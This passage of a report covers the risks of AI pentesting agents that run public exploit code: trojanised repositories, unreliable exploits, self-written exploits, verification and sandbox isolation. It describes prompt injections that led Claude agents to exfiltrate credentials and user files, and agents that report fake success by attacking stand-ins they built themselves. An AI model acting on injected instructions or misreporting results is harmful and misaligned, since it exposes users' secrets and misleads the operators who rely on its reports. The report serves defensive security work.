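MUT-1244 also made it harder to check one source against another. Datadog's list includes six repositories for CVE-2019-11248, each under a different account, and an agent that compared them might take their similarity as confirmation. The accounts also starred and forked each other's repositories. Two vulnerability information services, Feedly and Vulnmon, automatically listed several of the repositories as exploits for the CVEs in the repository names.

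The attacker advertised exploits for old vulnerabilities as well as new ones, including five repositories for CVE-2001-1473, which was more than 20 years old. An operator who let the agent use unknown repositories only for older CVEs would still have been exposed.

### How the risk adds up

If a share *p* of repositories is malicious and an agent picks *n* of them at random, the chance that it picks at least one malicious repository is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is 2.5%, the chance is 22% for 10 repositories and 92% for 100.

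| Share of repositories that are malicious | Chance of at least one in 10 | Chance of at least one in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% (the Leiden estimate) | 22% | 92% |
| 1.8% (low end of its sampling range) | 17% | 84% |
| 0.25% (ten times lower) | 2% | 22% |
| 0.05% (fifty times lower) | 0.5% | 5% |

The calculation assumes that each pick is random and independent. Treating the result as the chance of an infection also assumes that every malicious repository would infect the test machine. None of these assumptions is quite true. For example, many trojanised exploits contain Windows programs, which do nothing on an ordinary Linux machine. The calculation should also count different repositories rather than tests, so an agent that runs one unchanged exploit against 100 servers has made one pick.

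Malicious repositories also cluster around particular CVEs. An agent looking for a CVE-2019-11248 exploit in late 2024 probably faced a risk much higher than 2.5%, while one looking for a flaw that attackers had ignored faced almost none. This makes the 92% figure less reliable for any particular operator, but an operator whose agent tests for many different CVEs should still expect it to download malware eventually unless something filters the repositories first.

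To keep the chance of running at least one malicious repository below 5% over 100 repositories, the operator needs a filter that cuts the malicious share to about 1 in 2,000.

### Most rejected repositories contain no working exploit

Malware is much rarer than code that doesn't do what it claims. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) reports that VulnCheck's researchers reviewed roughly 20,000 public exploits and write-ups in 2025 and more than 17,800 by mid-August 2026. GitHub supplies between 14% and 20% of the exploit code they track each year. They accepted about 51% of the GitHub exploits in the couple of years before 2026 and about 45% in 2026.

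The reviewers most often rejected a repository because it contained no exploit. Some of these were empty placeholders, and many were AI-written summaries of the vulnerability. The second most common reason was AI-generated code that looked like an exploit but didn't work. The reviewers also rejected malicious code, deliberately unreadable code, links to exploits for sale, and forks. Peterson gives no figure for malicious repositories but writes that they are not a very large portion, which fits the Leiden estimate.

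VulnCheck sells curated exploit data, so it benefits if customers think the free alternative is poor. Its acceptance rate also isn't quite a success rate. The reviewers reject forks as unoriginal, even when the exploits in them work. They also reject scripts that check for a vulnerability without exploiting it, although a good check might be all an agent needs. But an accepted exploit may still fail against a particular server. Even so, the company has more experience with this kind of review than almost anyone, and 45% is a reasonable starting point.

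An agent could easily miss some of the fakes. Peterson examines one for CVE-2026-55200, a memory flaw in the software library libssh2. The code waits for the target to connect back and open a command line, as many real exploits do. But an attacker can reach the flaw only by sending data encrypted in a particular way, and the fake doesn't encrypt anything. A reviewer has to know about this requirement to be sure the code can't work.

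Some of the malicious repositories were easier to recognise. One was a copy of VulnCheck's own scanner for CVE-2023-36845 with an added function that assembled a command letter by letter, then used it to download and run a program. An agent could have found the addition by comparing the copy with the original. A fake exploit for the cPanel flaw CVE-2026-41940 contained a block of text that had been encoded twice, which a reviewer should always decode before approving the code.

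Peterson writes that GitHub has removed almost every repository VulnCheck reported, usually within a week. The Leiden group reported its findings in October 2022 and June 2023, but by March 2025 GitHub had removed only five repositories from the collection for breaking its terms. Much of the difference is probably because VulnCheck reports cases that a person has examined, while the first Leiden list contained thousands of unconfirmed ones. An agent that searches within hours of a disclosure will reach these repositories before GitHub removes them.

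### How little a failed exploit proves

Because so many exploits don't work, a failed attempt is weak evidence about whether the target is vulnerable. Suppose an agent tests 2,000 servers, each for a different vulnerability and with a different exploit. Half of the servers are vulnerable. Each exploit has a 45% chance of working at all, and a working exploit succeeds against a vulnerable server 90% of the time. These figures are illustrative, although the 45% is VulnCheck's acceptance rate.

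The agent will confirm 405 of the 1,000 vulnerable servers (45% of 1,000 is 450, and 90% of 450 is 405). It will fail on the other 595 and on all 1,000 servers that aren't vulnerable, so 37% of its 1,595 failures will be on vulnerable servers. A failed test therefore lowers the probability that a server is vulnerable from 50% to 37%, which is too small a drop to justify leaving it unpatched.

The calculation also assumes that the agent never reports a success by mistake, so it depends on an independent check of each success.

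Other estimates of how often exploits work don't change the result much. In *Real-World Usability of Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts*, Dang, Li and colleagues (2025) had security researchers try to reproduce 150 CVEs from published exploits and instructions. Using only the published material, they reproduced 28% of all the CVEs and 34 (41%) of the 83 for which the published method was to run code. About 63% of Mai and colleagues' packaged exploits worked. If the calculation uses 28% instead of 45%, there is a 43% chance that the server is vulnerable after an exploit fails. With 63%, the chance is 30%.

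Dang and colleagues reproduced 79% of the 150 CVEs once they had combined several reports on the same vulnerability, filled in missing details and fixed errors, partly with a language model's help. Of the 83 that relied on running code, only four still failed. An agent can make these repairs itself. But the researchers knew that the systems they had built were vulnerable, so a failure always meant that something was wrong with the exploit or the set-up. An agent testing a client's server doesn't know whether the server is vulnerable, so it can't tell whether to keep debugging or accept that the server is patched.

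Only 0.8% of the exploit reports in the study's large collection included a recognisable description of what a successful attack looks like, so the published material rarely helps an agent decide whether an exploit worked.

Trying more exploits helps only if they differ from one another. If two unrelated exploits fail, the probability in the example drops to 26%, and if six fail, it drops to about 4%. Six copies of the same empty file, which an agent could easily have collected for regreSSHion, would count as only one exploit. Each new repository also adds a risk of downloading malware. If each has a 2.5% chance of being malicious, six random picks have a 14% chance of including at least one that is.

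It is better to run a control test first, on a server known to be vulnerable. If the exploit works there, the agent can replace the 45% in the calculation with 100%, and a failure on the real target then lowers the probability of vulnerability to 9%. One exploit with a control test is almost as informative as five without one, and carries much less malware risk. But a control test isn't always possible. Dang and colleagues couldn't build a vulnerable system for some of the CVEs, often because the software was proprietary or the old version was no longer available.

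### How well language models review exploits

The Exploit Intelligence Platform is the online index that gave some regreSSHion exploits labels that are hard to believe. It used a language model to sort more than 70,000 exploits into categories such as working exploits, scanners, write-ups and trojans. The operators say they found dozens of confirmed trojans and hundreds of suspicious repositories.

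They consider language models surprisingly good at this work, but they publish no error rate. If 2.5% of the 70,000 exploits were malicious, that would be about 1,750, considerably more than "dozens" and probably more than "hundreds". The model may have missed many of them, or the index may contain a larger share of safe exploits than GitHub does, but the published numbers aren't enough to tell which.

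The three examples that the platform presents in detail also show how loosely it uses the word "trojan":

- A supposed exploit for CVE-2024-28085 imitates the Linux password prompt and sends what the user types to a control server. But the address in the published code is 127.0.0.1, which always means the machine the program is running on. In that form it would not send the password to anyone else.
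- A supposed exploit for the Palo Alto firewall flaw CVE-2024-3400 installs a hidden startup file that reads the firewall's logs and puts the results into its web pages. This makes sense on a hacked firewall but would achieve little on a tester's laptop, so the repository may simply be a copy of malware from a real attack.
- The third contains a command that deletes every file on the machine. Its author describes it as a decoy meant to teach people to read code before running it.

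An agent should refuse to run any of the three, so the labels are useful. But as published, none of them would have sent a tester's passwords to an attacker, so a count that includes such cases doesn't measure how many attackers are targeting testers.

Researchers have measured the accuracy of automated review mostly on other kinds of code. *Unveiling A Hidden Risk* (2024) used ChatGPT to find GitHub repositories that contained malware presented as educational. The researchers checked 100 of the repositories ChatGPT had labelled malicious and agreed with 85 of the labels. They didn't measure how many malicious repositories it missed, and the model is long out of date. *MalTotal* (2026) began with a pilot study of DeepSeek-V3 on malicious code in several programming languages, but the pilot included no harmless code, so it couldn't measure the false-alarm rate.

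Software packages have received more attention than exploit repositories. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) ran an automated detector on 91,949 packages from PyPI over 37 days, or nearly 2,500 a day. The detector found an average of 2.48 malicious packages a day and raised about two false alarms a day. Its false-alarm rate was below 0.1%, but slightly less than half of its warnings were wrong. *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages* (2026) compares 13 language models on a similar task.

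These results probably don't carry over to exploits, which often have a legitimate reason to open a remote shell. A model that detects malicious packages well could reject most genuine exploits, or learn to ignore the behaviour that identifies a fake. Package detectors are better suited to checking the packages an exploit installs, which should look like any other packages.

The most relevant measurement for exploits is still the Leiden check of VirusTotal's results, in which the analyst confirmed that 33 of the 101 flagged repositories were malicious. None of these studies measures how often a current language model recognises a trojanised exploit among genuine ones.

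In an invented example, such a model reviews 1,000 repositories, 25 of them malicious. It catches 90% of the malicious ones and wrongly rejects 10% of the rest, so the agent loses about 98 harmless repositories. About 0.3% of the repositories that pass are malicious, so an agent that runs 100 of them has a 25% chance of running at least one that is malicious. To lower that chance to 5%, the model would have to catch about 98% of malicious repositories. Attackers can make detection harder by testing their repositories against the same publicly available models before publishing them.

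An operator who wants to rely on model review can test its accuracy first. The test needs both known trojanised exploits and genuine ones, because a model that rejected everything would score perfectly on trojanised ones alone. El Yadmani and colleagues offer to share their collection privately with academic and industry researchers, but it contains nothing for CVEs issued after August 2024, so the operator would have to add recent cases such as ChocoPoC.

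## Avoiding unknown repositories: reviewed collections and exploits the agent writes itself

An agent doesn't have to judge which unknown repositories are safe if it only runs exploits from a collection whose maintainers have checked them, or exploits it writes itself. Both options reduce the number of vulnerabilities it can confirm, and an agent that writes its own exploits still takes in a lot of outside material.

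### An agent that works through Metasploit

*PentestMCP* (Ezetta and Feng, 2025) connects a language model to ten tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for models to use outside programs. One tool runs the port scanner nmap, one sends web requests, and one runs the Nuclei scanner. The other seven operate Metasploit, so the agent can search for a module, read its description, run it, and send commands through any connection it opens.

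In one test, Claude Opus 4 attacked a server with CVE-2017-5638, the flaw in the web software Apache Struts that led to the Equifax breach. The agent scanned the server, got three possible CVEs from Nuclei and searched Metasploit for one of them. It read the module's description, chose a payload (the code that an exploit delivers to the target), filled in the addresses and got a command line on the server. Because it used a Metasploit module, it didn't have to choose between unknown repositories or install an exploit's packages.

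GPT-5 did much the same with EternalBlue, the Windows flaw that the WannaCry ransomware used. Its first attempt left out a required field, which produced an error message from the operator's own tool, not from a stranger's repository. GPT-5 then reread the module's description and tried again.

A reviewed module doesn't guarantee a correct test. Of four other models that Ezetta and Feng compared, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash exploited both flaws, while GPT-4o and Grok 4 exploited neither. GPT-4o failed on Struts because it picked a payload for the wrong processor type. These models are old, and newer ones would probably make fewer such mistakes. Both flaws date from 2017 and have well-known modules, so the tests don't measure how often an agent would find a module for a recent CVE.

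On the Struts server, o3 ignored Metasploit, wrote its own exploit and sent it with the web request tool. This was harmless to the test machine, because sending a request doesn't run a stranger's code on it. But an agent with a command line and internet access could also bypass Metasploit by downloading code from GitHub. An operator who wants only reviewed exploits has to remove the agent's other ways of getting or sending exploits, because an agent given Metasploit may not use it.

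### What the maintainers check

Metasploit, Exploit-DB and Nuclei all accept contributions from the public, but their maintainers check different things.

Rapid7 maintains Metasploit with help from volunteers. The person who submits a module explains how to reproduce its result, and a maintainer reads the code and normally runs it against a vulnerable system. If the product is hard to obtain, the maintainer may rely on a recording of network traffic instead. Most modules are single files that use Metasploit's own functions for web requests and connections, so reviewers have less code and fewer packages to check than with a typical GitHub exploit. Modules also have a reliability ranking, and many include a note on whether they can crash the target. An operator can use this information to keep an agent from causing outages like those in the LDAPNightmare case.

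OffSec, a security training company, runs Exploit-DB. Its staff screen submissions and mark an entry as verified after confirming that the exploit works, but many entries lack the mark. Most entries are standalone scripts, and some need packages from PyPI. Even a verified script can therefore install a package that OffSec never saw, or a newer release of a package than the one OffSec saw.

ProjectDiscovery maintains the public Nuclei templates. Automated tests check each template's format, and the maintainers look for evidence that it detects a vulnerable system. Most templates don't run any of the contributor's code on the test machine, and Nuclei refuses to run the few that can unless they have a valid digital signature. The bigger problem for confirmation is that some templates only read a version number, which is unreliable because fixes can be backported without changing it. An agent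 needs to check what a template tests before it reports a match as a confirmed vulnerability.

These reviews offer real protection because someone who understands exploits reads the code before the public gets it, though none of them is mainly a search for malware. But the testing tool MDUT Extend included a trojanised MongoBleed exploit, so an operator shouldn't assume that every established tool has had such a review.

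### Keeping approved code from changing

Collections change almost daily, so an operator also needs to keep the agent on the approved version. Metasploit and the Nuclei templates are both Git projects. Git identifies each saved state of a project by a hash calculated from its contents and history, and an operator who records that hash can fetch exactly the same files later. Recording a branch name such as "main" isn't enough, because the branch moves to a new state whenever the maintainers add changes.

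An exploit's packages need the same treatment. If a requirements file names a package without a version, pip installs the newest suitable release. The operator can specify an exact version and add a SHA-256 hash of the package file. pip then compares each download with the recorded hash and stops if they differ. It also requires a hash for every transitive dependency. With ChocoPoC, pip would have stopped at skytext until somebody added it to the exploit's requirements file.

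Developers often generate such lists automatically from whatever pip has just installed. A list made this way would have included skytext's hash, and every later installation would have included the same malware. A matching hash shows only that a file hasn't changed since somebody recorded its hash, so the review has to come first. Hashes also don't cover anything the exploit downloads while it runs, like the command in the 0DIN demonstration.

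Pinning adds almost no overhead per run, but it delays the agent's access to new exploits. A frozen copy of Metasploit has no module for a CVE published after the copy was made. An operator could update the copy every day and review only the changes, which is much less work than reviewing a new repository for each vulnerability.

### What a reviewed collection leaves out

Limited coverage is the larger drawback. Mai and colleagues found that Metasploit covers only about half as many remotely exploitable CVEs as GitHub, and that TermiAgent had 30% fewer successful break-ins without the GitHub exploits. The gap in usable exploits is probably smaller than the gap in CVE counts, since fewer than half of the GitHub exploits pass VulnCheck's review.

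The delay can be short for a famous flaw. An agent that waited for Metasploit's React2Shell module lost about a day, during which most of the alternatives didn't work anyway. But React2Shell had the whole industry's attention. A module for a flaw in a less popular product may take months or never appear, and an agent that can write its own exploit is most useful in these cases.

### Agents that write the exploit

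Lotfi and colleagues at Purdue University built a pipeline that starts from a CVE record and produces a vulnerable system and an exploit for it. GPT-4o extracts the affected product and versions, then looks for more detail in the linked pages and elsewhere on the web. It works out the attack's preconditions and post-conditions, designs one or more containers, then writes the exploit and runs it. Any errors go back to the model, which revises the code and tries again.

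The pipeline reproduced 71 of 102 CVEs at an average cost of about $0.50 per CVE. A successful exploit took 4 minutes and 25 seconds on average. Seven of the successes needed brief hints from a person, and four needed a person to confirm the result.

An operator will probably get worse results on a client's servers. The researchers chose open-source software, and at least 15 of the 71 successes involved flaws in TensorFlow, a machine-learning library. An exploit for such a flaw can be a short Python program that calls one function with bad input. The pipeline failed on Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in server software, because it couldn't set up the vulnerable system.

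Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026) tried a similar approach on a much larger scale in *CVE-Genie*. Their system divides the work among several agents, which collect information, rebuild the vulnerable software, write the exploit and write a program to check it. Critic models review the last three stages and send the work back if they find problems. With up to three attempts per CVE, the system reproduced 428 of 841 CVEs published between June 2024 and May 2025.

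The average cost was $2.77 per CVE. If that average includes the failures, each working exploit cost about $5.40. A single agent with the same tools reproduced none of 15 CVEs that the full system handled reliably. The single agent used o3, and newer models may need less of the full system's structure.

*AXE* (Sajadi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to confirming a vulnerability on a running target. The agents are given a running web application, its source code, the suspected type of weakness and the lines where it may be. One agent plans, another reads the code, and a third sends requests to the application. An outside evaluator checks the result after each attempt, and the planner uses the feedback to revise the plan.

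AXE exploited 12 (30%) of the 40 vulnerabilities in CVE-Bench, a collection of critical web flaws, within five runs. It exploited four when the researchers withheld the source code and the suspected location of the flaw, the same number as each of two other tools that had only the running application. AXE used GPT-4o, so the 30% rate is a poor guide to what a current model could do. Having the source code will probably still help newer models, but an operator testing a client's proprietary software often won't have it.

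### Harder targets

Complex services were much harder for agents than libraries. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction*, screened 20 agents on three CVEs and tested the best three on 80. The coding agent OpenHands did best with Claude Sonnet 4, reproducing 22.5% of the 80 in three tries. It reproduced 63% of the prototype pollution flaws, which affect JavaScript libraries and need little setup, but none of the SQL injection flaws, which let an attacker send commands to a website's database.

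Much of the difficulty came from databases, configuration and logins. In a separate experiment on 12 SQL injection flaws, the same combination triggered 67% when the researchers supplied a login token, 50% when it had to log in by itself and 8% when it got no help with logging in. An operator can therefore improve the results a lot by giving the agent an account on the target, although malware could also steal that account's credentials.

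*ReproBench* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on a harder task, giving them only the CVE numbers of 30 flaws in routers, cameras and similar devices. The agents had to find each device's firmware (its built-in software), unpack it, get the vulnerable program running on an ordinary computer and attack it. Each model tried each CVE three times, for 450 runs. Only 8 of the 150 model-CVE pairs produced a successful attack on the real program.

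Some agents gave up too easily. In 14 of 15 runs on one Xiaomi flaw, the agent assumed that the firmware was unavailable. In the remaining run, the agent found it on the manufacturer's download site. GLM-5.2 did best overall, which He and colleagues attribute to its persistence and better fallback plans.

| Study | What the agent had | Best reported result | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lotfi and colleagues | CVE record, web search | 71 of 102 CVEs | about $0.50 per CVE |
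| Ullah and colleagues | CVE record, source code, patches and advisories where available | 428 of 841 CVEs | $2.77 per CVE |
| Sajadi and colleagues | Running target, source code, type and location of the weakness | 12 of 40 CVEs | about 8 minutes per finding in a case study |
| Liu and colleagues | Source code, CVE description | 18 of 80 CVEs | $1.68 to $2.19 per success |
| He and colleagues | CVE number | 8 of 150 model–CVE pairs | $0.89 per run |

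The tasks differ too much for the rows to be read as a ranking. The cost per run can also understate the cost of a success. The ReproBench runs with cost records came to $329 in total, and 16 runs triggered a flaw in real firmware. That is about $21 per success, even though two of the five models were free to use.

For an operator testing a client's router, the ReproBench result is too pessimistic in one respect, because the router is already running and the agent can skip the stage where most attempts failed. Otherwise, laboratory results are too optimistic, since all five studies used copies on which an agent can often read the source code, attach a debugger and restart the software after a crash. The researchers also knew the flaw was there. On a live server the agent may have none of these advantages, and each failed attempt may disrupt someone's work.

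A sensible compromise is to develop the exploit on a copy of the target and then run the finished version against the real one. The copy can also be used for the control test. CVE-Genie saves a snapshot of the vulnerable machine with each exploit. This approach won't work for products the operator can't copy, which is partly why the researchers at Purdue left out commercial software.

### What still comes from outside

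An exploit that the agent "writes itself" may largely be someone else's code. If CVE-Genie finds a published proof of concept, its exploit-writing agent reproduces it and runs it to check that it works. Such code was available for roughly 54% of CVE-Genie's successes and for 48 of the 71 at Purdue. A model that rewrites a short script might drop a strange download command, but it could easily keep a line that loads an innocent-looking package such as frint. None of the five studies tested this kind of rewriting on trojanised code.

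The agent may also need files that it can't write. The CVE record for one TensorFlow flaw, CVE-2023-25667, suggests that a 346-frame video is enough to trigger it, but that didn't work. The Purdue pipeline's exploit instead downloads the 519-frame GIF used in a linked proof of concept. Images are normally harmless, but the agent feeds this one to a program it chose for mishandling images.

In successful ReproBench runs, the agents searched manufacturers' sites and community archives for firmware. Some D-Link images were encrypted, and the agents needed a special tool to decrypt them. A few agents analysed programs taken from proof-of-concept repositories, which this approach is supposed to avoid.

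Building a vulnerable copy of the software brings in more code. CVE-Genie usually installs the old version of a library with pip or npm, and builds it from source if that fails, so the risk from dependencies remains. Ullah and colleagues describe their virtual machine as offline, but in their worked example the agent installs a library with pip, so the machine must have been able to get packages from somewhere. The Purdue pipeline instructs the model to pin its dependencies so that others can repeat the result. Because the model picks the versions, pinning preserves a choice that nobody has reviewed.

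Advisories and code snippets can also carry prompt injections. The Purdue pipeline searches GitHub and the wider web, and CVE-Genie copies text from pages that the CVE record links to. Neither paper reports an attack through this route, but both systems are still exposed because the agent that reads the text, or a later one that relies on its summary, can run commands.

An operator can cut out much of this material with a moderate loss in the number of vulnerabilities reproduced. Ullah and colleagues tested this on 15 CVEs that their system could reliably reproduce. The system still reproduced 11 when it had the developers' patch but no advisories or published exploits, and 9 when it had only the CVE description. These were easy cases, so the loss would probably be larger on a typical list.

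Exploits also take longer to write with less information. For a flaw in sqlparse, a Python library that reads database commands, writing an exploit took 5 minutes and $0.27 with full information, and 9 minutes and $0.67 without the advisory. With only the description, the first run failed, and the two runs together took 20 minutes and $4.50. Even that costs much less than an infected test machine. Reading a patch also carries some risk, but the patch comes from the developers of software the client already runs.

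AXE goes further by working without internet access, advisories or public exploits during a test. The researchers did use advisories and public exploits beforehand to work out where each flaw was. In a case study on Letta, a platform for building AI agents, they used the code scanner Semgrep to locate possible flaws instead. AXE turned four of the nine relevant scanner warnings into working exploits, including one for a flaw that had no public advisory. An operator with the source code could therefore do without strangers' exploits for at least some web flaws.

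An agent that writes its own exploit avoids the simplest danger, which is running a ready-made trojanised one. The test machine still needs isolation because the agent still installs packages and reads text from outside sources.

### Why the exploit's own output is not evidence

A success message is no more reliable as proof when the agent writes the exploit itself. The Purdue prompts call for messages such as "VULNERABILITY_TRIGGERED" when the expected effect appears, but the same model writes the exploit, the test and the message. Lotfi and colleagues found that the model could still "simulate" success, and that a person might have to review the code.

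In 204 of ReproBench's 450 runs (45.3%), the agent built a stand-in for the device, such as a small Python server with the same type of flaw, and attacked that instead. The results often included a real crash and a convincing report. An agent that did this during a client's test could report a patched router as vulnerable without attacking it.

Running without errors isn't good evidence either. In Liu and colleagues' study, 70% of the exploits that OpenHands wrote with Claude Sonnet 4 ran properly, but only 21.3% triggered the vulnerability.

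CVE-Genie shows how much depends on the design of the check. The sqlparse flaw makes Python stop with a "RecursionError", meaning a function has called itself too many times. The system's first checking program looked for that word in the exploit's output and for a sign that the exploit had ended with an error. A two-line script that printed the word and exited with an error would have passed.

After criticism from another model, the system wrote a better check. It confirms that the installed version of sqlparse is vulnerable, catches the actual error, and makes sure that the error came from the right file in the library. This protects well against honest mistakes but only weakly against a malicious exploit, which runs in the same Python process as the check and could tamper with it.

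### A secret on the target

A stronger check relies on something that neither the agent nor the exploit can know in advance:

1. The target's owner saves a long random string in a file on the target. Only the account that the exploit is supposed to take over can read the file.
2. A checking program on a separate machine keeps a copy, which the agent can't reach.
3. The agent runs the exploit and submits whatever it retrieves.
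4. The checking program compares the two strings, and the owner deletes the file.

The agent can't guess the string, and a stand-in built on the test machine won't contain it. A familiar system file is less convincing evidence. The PentestMCP agent retrieved the Linux password file from the Struts server, but much of that file is the same on every Linux machine, so a model could produce a believable one from memory.

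CVE-Genie also uses a secret "flag", but its checking program holds the flag and prints it when the program's conditions are met. The flag proves only that those conditions were met, so the result is no more reliable than the conditions the model wrote.

AXE's evaluator is closer to a planted-secret check because it checks for effects on the target. In the Letta case, AXE read a sensitive file from the server and submitted its contents. For a flaw in a WordPress plugin, the evaluator checked whether the account AXE created had administrator rights.

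Many flaws don't let an attacker read a file, so they need other evidence. He and colleagues list what they accept for each type, provided that it comes from the real program:

| Type of flaw | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Command injection | Output of a command, a new file, or a connection to an outside server |
| Authentication bypass | A request that succeeds without a login, compared with a logged-in one |
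| Server-side request forgery (the target contacts an address that the attacker chooses) | A log entry on a server that the tester controls |
| SQL injection | Leaked data, error messages, or answers that change with the question |
| Buffer overflow | A crash, or a report from a memory-checking tool |
| Denial of service | The service stops or can't be reached after the request |

The tester can strengthen several of these by putting a random string in the name of the new file or in the address that the target should contact, which makes it much harder to mistake unrelated activity for success. The methods in the last two rows usually require a crash, so they are better used on a copy than on a live server.

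Retrieving a planted secret proves that the agent got in, but the agent might have used a weak password or a different flaw. The operator can check the target's logs to see which request gave access. Retrieving the secret also doesn't show whether the exploit infected the test machine.

Planting the string requires access to the target, and an owner with that access could often check whether the patch is installed instead. The test is most useful when that check leaves doubt, for example about whether an unusual configuration blocks the attack. Placing one file by hand takes a few minutes, but an owner with hundreds of servers would need to automate the job.

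Strict checks also reject some real successes. Ullah and colleagues reviewed 50 attempts that CVE-Genie had reported as failures and found that the exploit was correct in 12 of them. They also reviewed 50 results it had accepted and found all of them correct, although with a sample that small the true error rate could be as high as about 6%. For denial-of-service flaws, the system sometimes relied on limits such as three seconds of delay or 300 megabytes of memory, so a faster or slower computer could change the result.

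This is a good tradeoff for an operator who acts on confirmed results, as long as the report lists the other vulnerabilities as "not confirmed" and leaves them open. Sajadi and colleagues treat AXE's failures this way and send them to a person for review, which matters because a failure can come from the agent's own mistake. In one case, AXE sent badly formed requests, got no reaction and attributed this to the application's defenses.

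## Isolating the run from credentials, networks and other systems

Restricting sources and reviewing code reduce the number of trojanised exploits that reach the test machine, but some will still get through. An operator can detect these by running the code in a sandbox and watching what it does. A sandbox can also contain them, limiting the damage they do even if nobody notices them.

Detection works only if the malware does something suspicious while it is being monitored. ChocoPoC stayed inactive outside the exploit it came with, so it would have passed many detection tests. Containment doesn't depend on detection. If there are no passwords on the test machine, malware can't steal any from it, whether it starts at once or waits a month.

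Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise from February 2026 in which a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine set-up work. The prompt told Claude to send the employee's Amazon cloud credentials to an outside address, and Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. The instruction came from the user, so Anthropic's classifiers had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and network connections would have stopped the theft. An exploit run is similar because the operator has also asked the agent to carry it out.

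Containment can make detection harder, because malware that can't reach its server may do nothing worth recording. Analysts often give it some internet access for this reason. An operator who cuts off the network can still log attempted connections. For example, an LDAP exploit that tries to contact Pastebin is almost certainly malicious.

### What belongs on the test machine

Each exploit should get a new test machine, which the operator deletes after the run. The operator has to save the logs elsewhere first. Deleting the machine removes any startup files and scheduled jobs that malware left behind, and stops malware from one client's test from reaching the next client's data. ReproBench (He et al.) gave each of its 450 runs its own container and discarded it afterwards.

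The test machine should hold no client data or credentials beyond what the exploit needs. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* lists files that often contain secrets, such as saved Git passwords, cloud access keys and package registry tokens. Leaving these off the machine is safer than relying on a sandbox to hide them. By default, Claude Code's built-in sandbox lets shell commands read almost the whole computer, and Anthropic supplies no ready-made list of credential files to block. If the exploit needs a login on the target, the owner can create a temporary account with few rights and delete it after the test.

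The agent, its memory and the access key for its language model should be on a different machine from the exploit. OpenAI's *Sandbox Agents* calls the agent's control program the harness and separates it from the "compute", the environment where the agent runs commands. This keeps malware away from the access key and the agent's memory. Anthropic warns that a prompt injection saved in an agent's memory reloads each time the agent starts, so one bad exploit could affect tests for other clients months later.

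Anthropic's deployment guide describes a different arrangement, in which the agent runs inside the isolated environment. A proxy outside the environment forwards the agent's network requests and adds the access key to each one. The agent has no access to the key, but the environment still needs a route to the model provider, and data can leak through that route. In an attack that outsiders reported to Anthropic, a malicious file carried hidden instructions and the attacker's own Anthropic key. Claude Cowork, the company's desktop agent for office work, followed the instructions and uploaded the user's files to the attacker's Anthropic account. The network rule allowed the upload because it went to Anthropic's address. Anthropic has since blocked requests that carry any key except the session's own. If the agent runs outside the test machine, that machine needs no route to a model provider.

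The operator should block all outbound traffic, including name lookups, except to the target. After analysing the fake regreSSHion archive, Kaspersky similarly recommended an isolated environment that can't reach external infrastructure. Blocking only ordinary DNS traffic would not be enough, because malware can hide its lookups in encrypted web requests, as YesWeHack found ChocoPoC did. The agent can usually give the exploit the target's IP address, so the test machine rarely needs to look up names. The firewall also has to run outside the test machine, because malware with administrator rights could switch off one running on it.

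An offline machine can't download packages, so the operator has to fetch them beforehand. When OpenAI's coding agent Codex works on cloud tasks, set-up scripts run with full internet access and the agent then works offline by default, according to OpenAI's *Agent internet access*. Exploits need a stricter set-up, because a malicious package could run its own code while the machine is online and send data out. A separate program can download the package files without running them, and the test machine can install them once it is offline. However, a genuine exploit that fetches a second tool will fail until the agent has requested that tool and someone has reviewed it.

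The exploit's output is untrusted too. It goes back to an agent with memory and other tools, so a prompt injection in a fake error message could do damage that the malware couldn't do from the test machine. An ordinary program between the test machine and the agent can limit this risk by passing on only what the agent needs, such as a short piece of the output and whether the exploit retrieved the secret planted on the target. Anthropic has a classifier inspect some tool results before Claude reads them, but acknowledges that this adds delay and isn't a perfect defence. The agent should therefore have no tools that could do much harm if it followed an instruction in the output.

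### Containers, gVisor and virtual machines

These three kinds of isolation differ mainly in how they treat the kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel controls the hardware and keeps programs apart. Programs send it requests, called system calls, to open a file or use the network.

| Technology | How it separates programs from the host | Anthropic's rating of the isolation | Performance cost |
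|---|---|---|---|
| Container | Gives programs their own view of files, processes and the network, but shares the host's kernel | Depends on the set-up | Low |
| gVisor | Handles most system calls itself, before they reach the host's kernel | Excellent if set up correctly | Medium to high |
| Virtual machine | Runs its own kernel | Excellent if set up correctly | High |

Containers are a poor choice for some exploits, even when the code contains no hidden malware. An exploit for a Linux kernel flaw, run in a container, attacks the host's own kernel. Under gVisor, the same exploit would mostly attack gVisor, so it would probably fail, and the result would be little evidence of whether the Linux kernel is vulnerable.

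According to Anthropic, pure calculation runs at about full speed under gVisor, simple system calls take about twice as long, and programs that constantly open and close files can run 10 to 200 times slower. Few network exploits open and close files constantly, so most would run well enough. But the delay might break an exploit that depends on precise timing, such as the one for regreSSHion.

Firecracker can start a small virtual machine in less than 125 milliseconds and adds less than 5 MiB of memory, but a full Windows machine takes much longer to start. Anthropic describes a dedicated virtual machine as the strongest separation in *Choose a sandbox environment*, but cautions in its deployment guide that virtual machines aren't automatically safer than gVisor. A virtual machine is still the better default for downloaded exploits because it can run Windows programs and provides an ordinary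 kernel.

Agent sandboxes have themselves had vulnerabilities, as the AI Now Institute points out, so the computer that hosts the test machine shouldn't hold anything valuable either.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI recommend

Claude Code has a setting that skips permission requests. Anthropic tells users to turn it on only inside a container, a virtual machine or the company's sandbox runtime, which applies operating-system restrictions to the whole program. The built-in shell sandbox isn't enough for unattended work, because the agent's file tools and some helper programs run outside it. Anthropic treats isolation as useful but optional in auto mode, which is too lenient for an agent that runs public exploits.

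OpenAI's Codex runs with network access off by default, in a sandbox that typically limits it to the current workspace, according to *Agent approvals & security*. For tasks that need the internet, OpenAI recommends allowing only the necessary domains and types of request, and always reviewing the agent's output and work log. OpenAI also tells developers, in *The next evolution of the Agents SDK*, to assume that attackers will attempt prompt injection and data theft, and to keep credentials out of the environment where model-generated code runs.

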